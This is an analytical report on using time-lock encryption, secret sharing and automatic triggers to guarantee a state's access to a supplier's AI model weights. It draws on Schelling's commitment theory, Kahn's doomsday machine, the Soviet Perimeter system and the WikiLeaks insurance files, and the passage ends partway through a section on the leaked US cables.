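# Time-lock encryption and automatic release triggers for guaranteed access to AI models

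## What an automatic release guarantee is and what it has to do

An automatic release guarantee is a promise to give a country access to an AI model it did not build. The state or company making the promise (the supplier) gives the other state (the recipient) an encrypted copy of the model and sets up a mechanism that makes the decryption key available on a set date or after a set event, without anyone having to approve it at the time. The idea comes from an older branch of cryptography intended for uses such as sealed auction bids, embargoed documents and delayed digital payments.

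The encrypted copy contains the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking the supplier again. Users of advanced models usually connect instead through an API, an online interface to the supplier's computers, which run the model and send back the answers. The supplier can close that connection at any time.

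### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose a state agrees to stop training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) in return for access to someone else's. It fulfils its side of the bargain early. Its researchers move abroad or into other work, its chips age, and after a few years it could not restart a national programme quickly. The supplier fulfils its side later, by providing access month by month, and by then it already has most of what it wanted. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party makes a commitment that is hard to reverse and the other can then reopen the terms.

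The promise can fail even if the supplier is honest. An election may bring in a government that always opposed the deal. A company may want to honour its contract, but its own government may forbid it. Commercial supply can also be unstable. OpenAI gave notice in August 2026 that it would stop supplying models to Grok Build, a rival's coding tool, and withdrew the notice in December, as 송 (2026) reported for the South Korean news site Wikitree.

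A supplier has reasons to keep its word. It earns money from access, cutting off one customer would frighten the rest, and the recipient can threaten to start training again. But these pressures are weakest when the recipient would most need them. Reputation matters less in a serious crisis, and the threat to resume training weakens with every year the recipient goes without training models. So it seems reasonable for a recipient state to want more than a promise. It is less clear how much the state should give up for a stronger guarantee, partly because a model falls further behind newer ones the longer it stays locked.

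### What current proposals offer

Most of the recent work on sharing AI across borders is called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from the concern that the gains from advanced AI may not spread widely by default. It considers sharing resources, access to AI systems and the proceeds, for instance through a bond that buys shares in AI companies and pays the dividends out internationally. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Non-proliferation is hard to reconcile with any guarantee that ends with a foreign state holding the weights, because anyone who gets readable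 weights can copy and alter them.

Some authors treat access as a reward for restraint. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists benefit sharing among the incentives that could persuade states that are not at the forefront of AI to join a treaty. A blog essay, *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests that the US could share narrow, defence-favouring models with competitor states in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which China might receive the previous generation of models. In that scenario, however, it is mainly the US that accepts limits on its AI work, under threat of war.

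*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways a US-led partnership of allied states and companies could give a participating state access to its model. Users in that state could connect directly to the partnership's API, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed entity there, which would then serve local users. A state with a working copy inside its borders is in a much stronger position than one with only API access, although the partnership could presumably still withdraw the licence.

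Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note offered as work in progress, comes closest to the bargain discussed here. It proposes an international AI developer modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that states created to run communications satellites. Nine founding members would lead it. Countries outside the project that agree to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing", and would get cheap but restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

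Whether a country keeps all this depends on a vote. The note's draft treaty classes a country's good standing, like any release of weights, as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. Votes depend on equity, of which the US holds 52% and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Together the nine founders have 67%, just over two thirds, so they could strip a country of its good standing without any outside votes. No coalition could reach two thirds without the US. This offers little reassurance to a state whose main worry is that Washington might one day cut it off.

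Forethought also proposes that, if technically feasible, the project encrypt its weights and give each founding member a part, with decryption requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders. This is meant to stop the US from taking the data centres and the model for itself. The scheme keeps a model closed until enough governments choose to open it, whereas a recipient that fears a cut-off wants a model that opens even if no government chooses to open it.

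None of the access arrangements above uses a time-lock or releases weights automatically. In each, someone still has to decide that access should continue when it is in dispute. Other proposals and private contracts between governments and developers may include a time-lock or automatic release.

### A dated promise: Grok 3

At least one developer has promised to release a model's weights by an approximate date, but with no time lock to enforce the promise. On 23 August 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had published the weights of Grok 2.5, and added that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months", as worded in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The Reuters article *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (Dey, 2025) reported the same plan.

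The six months ended in late February 2026. Earlier that month, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), Musk answered "Yes" when someone on X asked about making Grok 3 openly available. The model was still unreleased about a year after the pledge, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a weak source because it summarizes a Reddit thread. In late 2026, xAI's listed repositories included weights for Grok-1 and Grok 2 but not for Grok 3.

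Musk had kept an earlier promise of the same kind. In March 2024 he announced that Grok-1 would be open within a week, and xAI published it six days later. So when he made the Grok 3 pledge in August 2025, outsiders had fair grounds to believe it.

The company could miss its date by doing nothing. If it had instead handed out a locked file in August 2025, with a working mechanism to release the key in February, the release would have happened unless somebody acted to prevent it. This change of default is the main benefit of an automatic release. However, one late release by one company is weak evidence about how states treat their treaty partners, and nobody had given up an AI programme in reliance on Grok 3.

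### Locking a large file with a short key

The running example is a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each in a one-terabyte file. For comparison, xAI's *Grok 2* has 269.5 billion parameters and takes up about 500 gigabytes, or close to two bytes per parameter. The supplier hands over the locked file on 6 December 2026, and the key should become available on 1 January 2029, a wait of 757 days, or about 65.4 million seconds.

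To lock the file, the supplier picks a random 256-bit (32-byte) key and encrypts the file with a standard cipher such as AES-256. The result is scrambled data about the same size as the original. Anyone with the key can decrypt it, but there are about 10^77 possible keys, and a machine testing a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. If the supplier chose the key properly and kept it secret, the recipient can therefore keep the encrypted terabyte on its own disks for years and learn nothing about the weights. The remaining task is to control who can get the key and when.

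WikiLeaks relied on the same separation in 2010, when it released a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted "insurance file" that thousands of people downloaded. *Time-lock encryption*, an online survey, reports that people generally assumed supporters held the key and would publish it if something happened to the organisation's founder, Julian Assange. The survey points out that a disaffected supporter could have leaked the key at any time, and that a lone key-holder could have lost it or refused to pass it on.

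One way to depend less on such people is to encrypt the key as well, which cryptographers call key wrapping. The supplier encrypts the 32-byte key under a second secret and hands over the wrapped key alongside the large file. The second secret might be the answer to a computation that takes two years, or a value that a public network will publish in January 2029.

Wrapping the key lets the supplier prepare a new lock for it without encrypting or sending the terabyte again. The supplier can also wrap the key in several ways at once, so that the file still opens if one mechanism stops working. However, the recipient can then open the file as soon as any one of the locks opens or is broken. The supplier also cannot withdraw a lock it has already sent, so if the recipient has kept a copy of the wrapped key from 2026, sending a stronger version in 2027 does not protect the file.

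The supplier can also split the key among several holders. The simplest method uses XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, if the key is 1011, the supplier gives one holder a random string, say 0110, and gives another holder the XOR of that string and the key, which is 1101. Either string alone is random bits, but XORing them gives back the key. The method extends to any number of holders, but all of them must provide their strings to recover the key.

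A more forgiving method lets any *k* of *n* holders rebuild the key. When *k* = 2, the supplier picks a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each holder a different point on it. Two points determine the line and so reveal the key, while one point is consistent with every possible key. For larger *k*, the supplier uses a curve that *k* points determine (a polynomial of degree *k* − 1), and does the arithmetic in a finite number system so that a single share leaks nothing.

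A higher *k* makes premature opening less likely but losing the key more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five holders and that each has a 10% chance of losing its share during the 757 days, independently of the others. If all five shares are necessary, the chance that the key is gone by 2029 is about 41%. If any three will do, it falls to under 1%. If each holder instead has a 10% chance of leaking its share to the recipient, the chance of a premature opening is one in 100,000 when all five shares are required and just under 1% when three are. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A government that can put pressure on one holder can often put pressure on three, particularly if they share a jurisdiction.

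### Triggers and failures

The trigger is whatever sets off the release, and it can be a date, the loss of a regular signal or an event. A date trigger makes the key available at a set time, such as 1 January 2029, whatever has happened in the meantime. With the second kind, which engineers call a dead-man switch, the supplier sends a regular signal for as long as it provides service, and the key is released when the signal stops. With an event trigger, the key is released after someone reports that a particular thing has happened, such as the supplier ending the recipient's access. A person, committee or service that reports outside events to a program is called an oracle.

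A date is the least demanding of these triggers because it doesn't require knowing how the supplier has behaved. But it is only loosely tied to the recipient's worry, which is losing service. If the supplier cuts off service in March 2027, the recipient is left with an unreadable file for 21 more months, and if relations stay excellent, the file opens anyway. Silence and event triggers match the worry more closely, but mathematics alone cannot detect a broken promise, so both bring back some dependence on signals or people.

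Each of these arrangements can go wrong in three ways. In an early opening, someone decrypts the file before the trigger, perhaps by stealing the key, colluding with enough holders of key shares, or finishing a computation faster than the supplier expected. In a false release, the locks work as designed, but the trigger fires without its condition being met. In a failed release, the condition is met but the file stays locked. Early opening is a risk with any trigger, whereas the other two take different forms from case to case.

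| Trigger | In the example | How a false release could happen | How a failed release could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 January 2029 arrives | The mechanism relies on a wrong clock | The network that should publish the opening value has closed down |
| Silence | The supplier's weekly signal stops | An outage blocks the signal while service continues | The supplier ends service but keeps sending the signal |
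| Event | A committee reports a cut-off | The committee makes a mistake or takes a bribe | The committee deadlocks or no longer exists |

Early opening and false release hurt the supplier, and possibly everyone else if the model is dangerous. Nobody can undo them once the recipient has copied the readable weights. A failed release hurts the recipient. The supplier could fix it by sending the key by hand, if it kept a copy, but a recipient that has to ask for the key is relying on a promise again. The two sides will therefore tend to disagree about design. Requiring more share-holders to agree, using longer computations and setting stricter conditions all protect the supplier, but most of these measures also make the file more likely to stay shut when it should open.

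Even a release that works perfectly delivers only a file, and the recipient still needs enough chips to run it. xAI's published launch instructions for Grok 2 divide the model across eight processors. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them to hold one copy of the weights, and many more to serve a whole country's users. Forethought's draft treaty gives members the right to buy chips of that class, a benefit that countries that are merely in good standing do not receive. A state that had stopped training frontier models but had not joined the project could therefore hold both the file and the key in January 2029 and still have too few chips to run the model.

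## Deciding whether to take the release out of human hands

Before choosing a lock or a trigger, the supplier has to decide whether it wants to give up the power to refuse. It could instead keep the key in a safe and promise to send it on 1 January 2029. That would leave it free to react if the model turned out to be dangerous or relations with the recipient broke down. Many of the arguments for giving up this kind of freedom, and some of the best arguments against it, come from Cold War writing on nuclear deterrence.

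### The case for binding oneself

Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a party can gain by destroying some of its own options. In one of his examples, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller knows what the house is worth to him and expects him to give way. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, he has to accept.

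Applied to AI access, the argument has four premises:

1. The recipient has to give something up before it knows what the supplier will do.
2. When the release falls due, the supplier may have reasons to refuse, and the recipient knows this.
3. The supplier can give up its power to refuse in a way that it cannot later reverse.
4. The recipient can confirm this before it gives anything up.

If all four hold, the supplier can obtain a concession that a promise alone could not. A state that stops training years before it gets the key is clearly in the position the argument describes. It is harder to be sure that the supplier's commitment is irreversible and that the recipient can check it.

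Schelling pointed out a weakness in the buyer's bet. The seller can bargain with the third person instead, threatening to accept $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing, and offering him a modest sum to release the buyer. Similarly, if five institutions hold shares of a key, a supplier that changes its mind can pressure them without talking to the recipient. According to Schelling, making the same bet with many people helps because it may cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

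Giving up a power can also protect whoever held it. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm. A robber gains little by threatening a bank manager who cannot open the vault. Similarly, a lobby or an ally that wants to block a release in 2029 has little reason to pressure ministers who cannot stop it. For an honest supplier that worries about its successors, this may be the most attractive feature of automation.

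Companies can often make believable promises without an automatic release mechanism, because courts enforce their contracts. Schelling describes the right to be sued as the power to make a promise, since few people would lend to a firm they couldn't sue. States seldom face a court that could force them to hand over a model's weights, so an automatic mechanism would have to provide part of that enforcement.

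### How certain a commitment has to be

A commitment can work without making the outcome certain. Schelling considers a defender who threatens a challenger with an act that would hurt them both. The challenger scores 0 if it backs down, 1 if it goes ahead unpunished and −*X* if it goes ahead and the defender punishes it. The defender scores 1, 0 and −*Y* in the same three cases. If the defender commits itself to punish with probability π, the challenger does better by backing down when

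0 > (1 − π) − π*X*, or π > 1/(1 + *X*).

The threat may fail anyway, perhaps because a message goes astray or the defender has misjudged its opponent. If the chance of this is *P*, the defender's expected score is 1 − *P* − *P*π*Y*. Suppose *X* is 4, *Y* is 9 and *P* is 10%. A threat of certain punishment then has an expected score of 0, which is no better than making no threat. A threat with π just above 20% is still enough to deter, and its expected score is about 0.72.

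The risk of accidents strengthens the case for the smaller threat. Schelling notes that a dog that bites trespassers may also bite people who are not trespassing. If a threat of certain punishment has a 5% risk of being carried out by mistake, and that risk is proportional to π, the probability of punishment, then cutting π to 20% reduces the risk to 1%.

The chance has to come from outside the threatener's control. A government that says it "may" retaliate, but will decide at the time, is admitting that it is not committed. Schelling imagines a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known probability of starting a total war. It keeps running until the opponent complies, and its owner cannot switch it off. So even a partial commitment requires giving up part of the decision.

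### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research organisation RAND, imagined an extreme form of automatic commitment in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine reprint of the passage, describes a device that would cost perhaps $10 billion and could destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

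Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank he co-founded. The doomsday machine is plainly frightening, and an enemy would have no obvious way to stop it. Kahn wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, it would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack.

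He rejected it because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people without any chance for a human being to intervene. Giving the trigger back to decision-makers did not solve the problem for him, since he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the entire world.

Kahn also considered a more ambitious version, in which a computer would enforce a list of rules for Soviet behaviour. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own, and the first rule on each side's list would probably forbid the other side's machine. Both commitments could then be fully credible even though they could not both be satisfied.

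### What the Soviet Union built

Kahn thought neither superpower would build a doomsday machine. The Soviet Union did build something resembling a milder device he called a Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically retaliate against the attacker without destroying everybody else. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave the order to fire back, so they built a system to get the order through. It was called Perimeter or Dead Hand, and it came into service in 1985 or 1986, depending on the account.

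Someone senior had to arm the system first. Otherwise it lay semi-dormant (Thompson, 2009, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*). *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), an article by a former American missile launch officer, describes how the General Staff armed it by sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a special radio station in the Moscow military district.

Once armed, Perimeter used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found signs of one, it checked the communication links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and there were no further signs of attack for a set time, probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down, because somebody with authority was presumably still alive. If the links were dead, Thompson writes, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

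Rockets then carried the launch order. Blair describes a buried low-frequency antenna that sent instructions to command rockets up to 600 miles away, which launched automatically. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets broadcast the order directly to the nuclear missiles below, so local crews did not have to act. On 13 November 1984, the Soviets tested this relay by launching a command rocket from Kapustin Yar. It sent the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

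Accounts conflict on how much the people in the bunker decided. Blair writes that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was totally automated. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build the system, told Thompson that the crew *could* launch, stressing "could". He also said that the high command had rejected several earlier designs with no human involvement.

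The journalist David Hoffman's account in *The Dead Hand* (2009) is close to Yarynich's. A passage from the book, quoted in Peck's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, gives three conditions under which duty officers could launch the command rockets: advance permission from above, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and a total loss of communications. Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic system and left the decision to three duty officers, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on Hoffman's website.

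The team Blair describes is also human, so the disagreement is mainly about whether its members had a real choice. Yarynich was in a good position to know, but as someone who built the system, he might also have wanted it to sound safe. Official sources do not settle the matter. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but its capabilities remain unknown, according to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Most likely, machines did the sensing and transmitting, while a person had to start the launch.

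### A secret commitment

A commitment can influence an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. The Soviet military told neither the Americans nor its own chief arms negotiator about Perimeter. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test but saw nothing remarkable in it at the time. According to a tribute in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich later called the secrecy "utter stupidity" because the system could not deter an adversary who had never heard of it. The United States, by contrast, kept crews in the air who could order retaliation, and made sure that Moscow knew.

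The Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the Americans would learn how to disable it. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, also told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. From December 1983, the US had missiles in West Germany that could arrive 10 to 15 minutes after radar detected them. A leader who saw an ambiguous signal and feared losing the power to retaliate would have a reason to fire at once. With Perimeter armed, he could wait to see whether anything exploded.

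This account of the design is plausible, but it comes from insiders speaking decades later and is weak evidence that Perimeter calmed anyone in an actual crisis. The system also created a risk, and RAND treats a false attack warning from it as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear conflict.

A locked file could similarly calm a recipient. If the supplier's API goes down for a week in 2027, a government with no fallback may feel it has to restart training immediately. A government that expects to get a working key can take the time to find out what went wrong. Only the recipient needs to believe in the guarantee for this to work, so it need not be public.

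### Petrov and the case for a human check

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a watch station south of Moscow, had about ten minutes to judge the warning, and reported it as a false alarm. In *The Dead Hand*, a review of Hoffman's book, Hunt credits him with probably saving tens of millions of lives. Petrov's job was to assess warnings and pass them on, so he could not have launched missiles himself. But if he had confirmed the attack, his report would have gone to leaders who already feared one and had only minutes to respond.

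The satellites had reported only five missiles, and Petrov later said he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few. He was relying on a general idea of how wars start, which was not in the readings in front of him. A fixed rule can include only the considerations that people thought of when they wrote it.

The chief designers of the Soviet warning system, by contrast, trusted its algorithm over an operator's judgement. Ryabikhin reports that they originally planned a visual channel through which an operator would help evaluate the satellite data, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be upset or tired. Operators kept a limited role and could argue for blocking a warning they thought was wrong.

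Petrov made the correct call one night in 1983, but that is little evidence of how often other officers would have done the same, so it cannot show which view was right. A human check can also become a formality. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that a soldier alone in the bunker, with a checklist and evidence that his country had just been destroyed, would surely launch. Yarynich answered that he could not say what he himself would do.

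For an access guarantee, Petrov's example supports having someone confirm that the trigger condition has been met. This check is valuable if the trigger is a missing signal or a reported cut-off, but nearly useless if it is a date. The example does not support letting the same person decide whether the release is still a good idea, because that would bring back the discretion that made the recipient want a guarantee.

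### Threats and access promises

Doubt about whether an officer would launch weakens a nuclear deterrent surprisingly little. If retaliation would be 99 times as bad for the attacker as a successful attack would be good, then by Schelling's formula any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter the attack. The attacker can therefore be deterred even if they think the officer will probably refuse to launch.

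To be effective, a promise of AI access must be more likely to be carried out than a nuclear threat must be, by a wide margin. Suppose the recipient values its own AI programme at 60 units and access to the model at 100. It should give up its programme in exchange for access only if it thinks the chance of release is above 60%. If the person controlling the release would block it half the time, the recipient should refuse, but a nuclear threat with the same 50% chance of being carried out could still deter an attack. In this respect, the case for automation is stronger for AI access than for nuclear weapons.

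It is weaker in another respect, because the supplier should expect to have to keep its promise. Schelling observes that someone making a threat loses most when it fails, whereas someone making a promise loses most when it succeeds. If a nuclear threat works, nobody carries it out, so threatening more than necessary may bring no extra loss. A date trigger would normally release the key on 1 January 2029, and the supplier would lose whatever it had promised beyond what the recipient needed. A supplier that would be horrified to see the file opened should therefore not offer it.

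A release triggered by a cut-off is partly a threat. The supplier has arranged to lose control of the weights if it ends the service, much as the house buyer arranged to lose $5,000. People who hold encrypted files as insurance against arrest rely on similar reasoning. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which restores nothing the victim has lost, a released model replaces at least some of the missing service. The recipient may therefore be tempted to set off the trigger itself, for example by provoking a cut-off, so the supplier has a reason to want tight conditions on release.

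The recipient also has to see the commitment in enough detail to believe it. The Americans watched Perimeter work in 1984 without learning what it was, and a recipient given a terabyte of encrypted data and an assurance about the key knows little more. Unless the recipient's own specialists can check what is in the file and how the release works, the supplier takes on the risks of automation and gains little credibility.

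Both sides may later want to undo the arrangement. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, neither party has any interest in seeing it carried out, yet they may be unable to agree on a way to call it off. A promise is normally easier to escape, because the party that received it can release the other. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that the locked model is very good at designing pathogens. Both governments might then want to keep it locked, but the key would still appear on schedule unless the design allowed cancellation by consent. If it did, the supplier could pressure a weak recipient to agree.

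A less drastic way to build trust is to divide the bargain into steps. Schelling imagines two people who will each give a million dollars to charity only if the other does. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one payment. A supplier could likewise hand over an older model each year while the recipient wound down its own programme in stages. Each side could stop if the other did, without any automatic mechanism. But the arrangement gets weaker towards the end, when the recipient has little left to withhold and the supplier can still stop. Automation might therefore be most useful for the last few steps.

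### When to automate

The checklist covers the consequences of a release first, and then whether anyone would believe it will happen, because no gain in credibility would justify releasing a model that could still help someone kill large numbers of people.

| Question | Automation can add credibility if | Automation mainly adds risk if |
|---|---|---|
| What if the release goes ahead as planned? | The supplier can accept a foreign state having the weights by then | The supplier is counting on never having to release them |
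| What if it happens by mistake? | The model is outdated enough for the harm to be limited | The model could still help someone to cause mass casualties |
| Would the supplier keep its word anyway? | A later government or owner may well want to refuse | It would almost certainly send the key by hand |
| Does the guarantee affect what the recipient does? | The recipient will stop training only if it has one | It has already stopped, or would stop for other reasons |
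| Can the recipient check the mechanism? | Its own experts can test it before the recipient gives anything up | It has to take the supplier's word that it works |
| Who could still block the release? | Only many independent parties acting together | One official, company or court |
| How clear is the trigger? | A machine can read it directly, as with a date | Someone has to decide who was at fault |

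## Handing over the locked file in advance

A supplier that wants an automatic release also has to decide where to keep the locked file until then. It can leave the terabyte-sized file with a custodian, such as a data centre in a neutral country, that hands it over when the trigger fires. It can instead deliver the file to the recipient at the start, or publish it for anyone to download.

### Custody or early delivery

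The file is easy to move, since a one-gigabit connection carries a terabyte in a little over two hours. But if a custodian holds the file, somebody could stop the transfer. A court could forbid it, the supplier's government could pressure the custodian's government, or the custodian could go out of business. If the key appears on 1 January 2029 but the file is stuck abroad, the recipient can't use the 32-byte key. Delivering the file early removes this risk, and from then on the supplier can withhold only the key.

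The drawback is that the supplier cannot take back a delivered copy, correct it or strengthen its encryption as code-breaking improves. Suppose engineers find in 2027 that the model has a hidden flaw that lets outsiders control it. If a custodian still holds the file, the custodian can replace it with a repaired one. If the recipient already has the file, the supplier can send a repaired version, but the recipient still has the old copy and the old key still opens it.

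Publishing the file makes it very hard to destroy, since nobody can find every copy. But any government, company or criminal group with a copy gets the model as soon as the key becomes public. The supplier can reduce this danger by adding a second lock that only the recipient's private key opens, so that strangers' copies serve only as backups. A thief who steals that private key then needs only the release key to open any copy. A state with several secure data centres can make its own backups, so private delivery seems better for most recipients.

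### The WikiLeaks insurance files

WikiLeaks has the longest public record of early distribution. In July 2010, days after disclosing tens of thousands of military reports, WikiLeaks posted a 1.4-gigabyte insurance file on its Afghan war documents page, according to The Register's *Wikileaks publishes encrypted 'insurance' file* (2010). WikiLeaks also copied the file to dozens of USB sticks and mailed them to supporters around the world, Australian Book Review reports.

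WikiLeaks did not say what would make it release the key. John Young, who ran the rival leak site Cryptome, was among those who guessed that it would publish the passphrase if the United States acted against Assange or his colleagues. WikiLeaks told the Associated Press (2010) that "as a matter of policy, we do not discuss security procedures".

In August 2013 WikiLeaks asked supporters to copy three much larger files, of 3.6, 49 and 349 gigabytes, in a tweet that the partisan American blog Legal Insurrection (2013) reproduced. This time it gave a reason, saying that it sometimes released encrypted versions of coming publications to "nullify attempts at prior restraint", as reported in ANI's *WikiLeaks releases 400GB of encrypted 'insurance' data* (2013). Prior restraint means blocking a publication before it happens, usually by court order. Once thousands of people hold the file, a court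 can keep its contents secret only by preventing the release of the key, which is short enough to read out over the telephone. In June 2016 WikiLeaks released another 88 gigabytes with the message "Protect our coming publications".

British police arrested Assange in December 2010, and no key was released. On 11 April 2019 they arrested him again, inside the Ecuadorian embassy in London, where he had lived for almost seven years. Ecuador's foreign minister said that Assange had installed "panic buttons" on his phone and had threatened dire consequences if he thought his life was at risk. The Week's *After Julian Assange's arrest, fate of 88GB 'insurance' files uncertain* (2019) reports that officials planned the arrest so that he could not reach the buttons. This account comes from a government that was defending its decision to expel him, and it does not show that the buttons were connected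 to the keys.

Nothing came out in the first days after Assange's arrest, according to *Assange's arrest prompts speculation about possible major data dumps*, a repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. No key seems to have appeared since.

Assange left prison in June 2024 under a deal with the United States, and then pleaded guilty in an American court in the Northern Mariana Islands. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) required him to do everything in his power to have unpublished material returned or destroyed, including material that WikiLeaks held. Lauria (2024) reports in *Assange Agreed to Destroy Unpublished Classified Material* that, according to his lawyer Barry Pollack, Assange had instructed the editor of WikiLeaks to destroy it. Pollack did not know how much of it still existed. The clause does not mention copies on other people's computers,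 and Borchers (2024), in *Zahlen, bitte! 2,325,961 Cablegate files from Wikileaks*, asked whether anyone could remove such files from the network.

If WikiLeaks destroyed every copy of a key, the matching file would stay unreadable on thousands of disks. The effect would be much the same as recalling the file, without anyone having to remove those copies. Early distribution therefore protects recipients against losing the file, but reading it still depends on the people who hold the key. A frightened or imprisoned key-holder may choose differently from the person who made the original plan.

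WikiLeaks never published a condition for releasing the keys to its insurance files, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition was met or whether the release failed. The key-holders may have had a plan and decided against it, or arrest may never have been the trigger. A state that relies on a locked model would be equally unable to tell whether a release was due unless the supplier had put the trigger in writing.

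### Edward Snowden's reported arrangement

Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, reportedly gave encrypted copies to many people rather than to a single custodian or the general public. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received the documents, told the Daily Beast in June 2013 that these people were spread around the world and did not have the passwords. According to Greenwald, Snowden said they would get access if anything happened to Snowden.

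That account of the plan is second-hand and does not establish who held the passwords, how they would have reached the others or what would have triggered their release. No known event has tested the plan. When WikiLeaks released its large files two months later, some of its followers speculated that the keys would come out if Snowden came to harm, but nothing in the WikiLeaks announcement connected the files to him.

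### What a published hash proves

In October 2016 Ecuador cut off Assange's internet connection at the embassy. On the 16th, WikiLeaks tweeted three strings of 64 characters, which Mediaite's *WikiLeaks Claims 'State Actor' Sabotaged Julian Assange's Internet Connection* (2016) reprinted. Each was labelled "pre-commitment" with the name of John Kerry (then the US secretary of state), Ecuador or the UK FCO (the British foreign ministry). Rumours spread that Assange was dead and that a dead-man switch had started to release keys. In fact he "had just been disconnected", as the BBC's *Wikileaks* put it. The strings were easy to mistake for keys because a 256-bit key written in hexadecimal is also 64 characters long.

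The strings were hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. So a publisher can post the fingerprint today and the file next year, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare. A match shows that the file existed when the publisher posted the fingerprint and that nobody has altered it since.

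The hash shows very little else. The file could be forged or trivial. The hash does not commit the publisher to releasing anything, and it cannot unlock an encrypted copy. Publishing it can still work as a threat, even if the publisher has nothing damaging. Thomas White, a British security researcher, took the tweets as a warning to the three named parties that WikiLeaks had more material to use against them, according to the Associated Press' *Mystery swirls around Assange's status at Ecuadorean Embassy* (2016).

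People also have to know whether a published hash is for the encrypted file or the document inside it. The Week noted doubts about an insurance file concerning Ecuador, because its hash did not match the download. The mismatch could mean that somebody had tampered with the file, but it would also occur if WikiLeaks had hashed the readable document, since the two have different hashes.

Encryption makes bluffing easy because well-encrypted data looks random. Someone who downloaded the 349-gigabyte WikiLeaks file in 2013 could not tell whether it held secret documents or noise. WikiLeaks may not have minded, since its opponents had to allow for the possibility that the file held damaging documents. But a recipient that is about to close its AI programme needs to know what it is getting. It can't learn this from a hash published by the supplier, because the supplier could publish a correct hash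 of a weaker model or of random numbers.

A joint inspection before the recipient gives anything up could help. Technicians from both sides would load the weights onto a machine with no outside connection, check that the model performs as well as the one the supplier offers through its API, and record the hash of the weights. They would then encrypt the weights on the same machine and record the hash of the locked file. The recipient could use the second hash to confirm that the terabyte file it received was the one its technicians saw encrypted, and repeat the check every few months to catch failing disks. After the release, it could use the hash of the weights to check that decryption had worked.

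Both sides would have to trust the machine, which is hard when one fears copying and the other fears a rigged test. The inspection also doesn't show whether the recipient will get the right key at the end. How the recipient can check that depends on the kind of lock.

### How a printed passphrase opened the US cables

WikiLeaks lost control of one locked file, which was not one of its insurance files. In the summer of 2010, Assange agreed to share about 250,000 US diplomatic cables with David Leigh, a journalist at the Guardian. He put an encrypted copy on a server and wrote the password on a slip of paper, leaving out one word that Leigh had to remember. *Leak at WikiLeaks* (Stöcker, 2011), an account written for Der Spiegel, reports that Assange then apparently left the file there, in a hidden folder.

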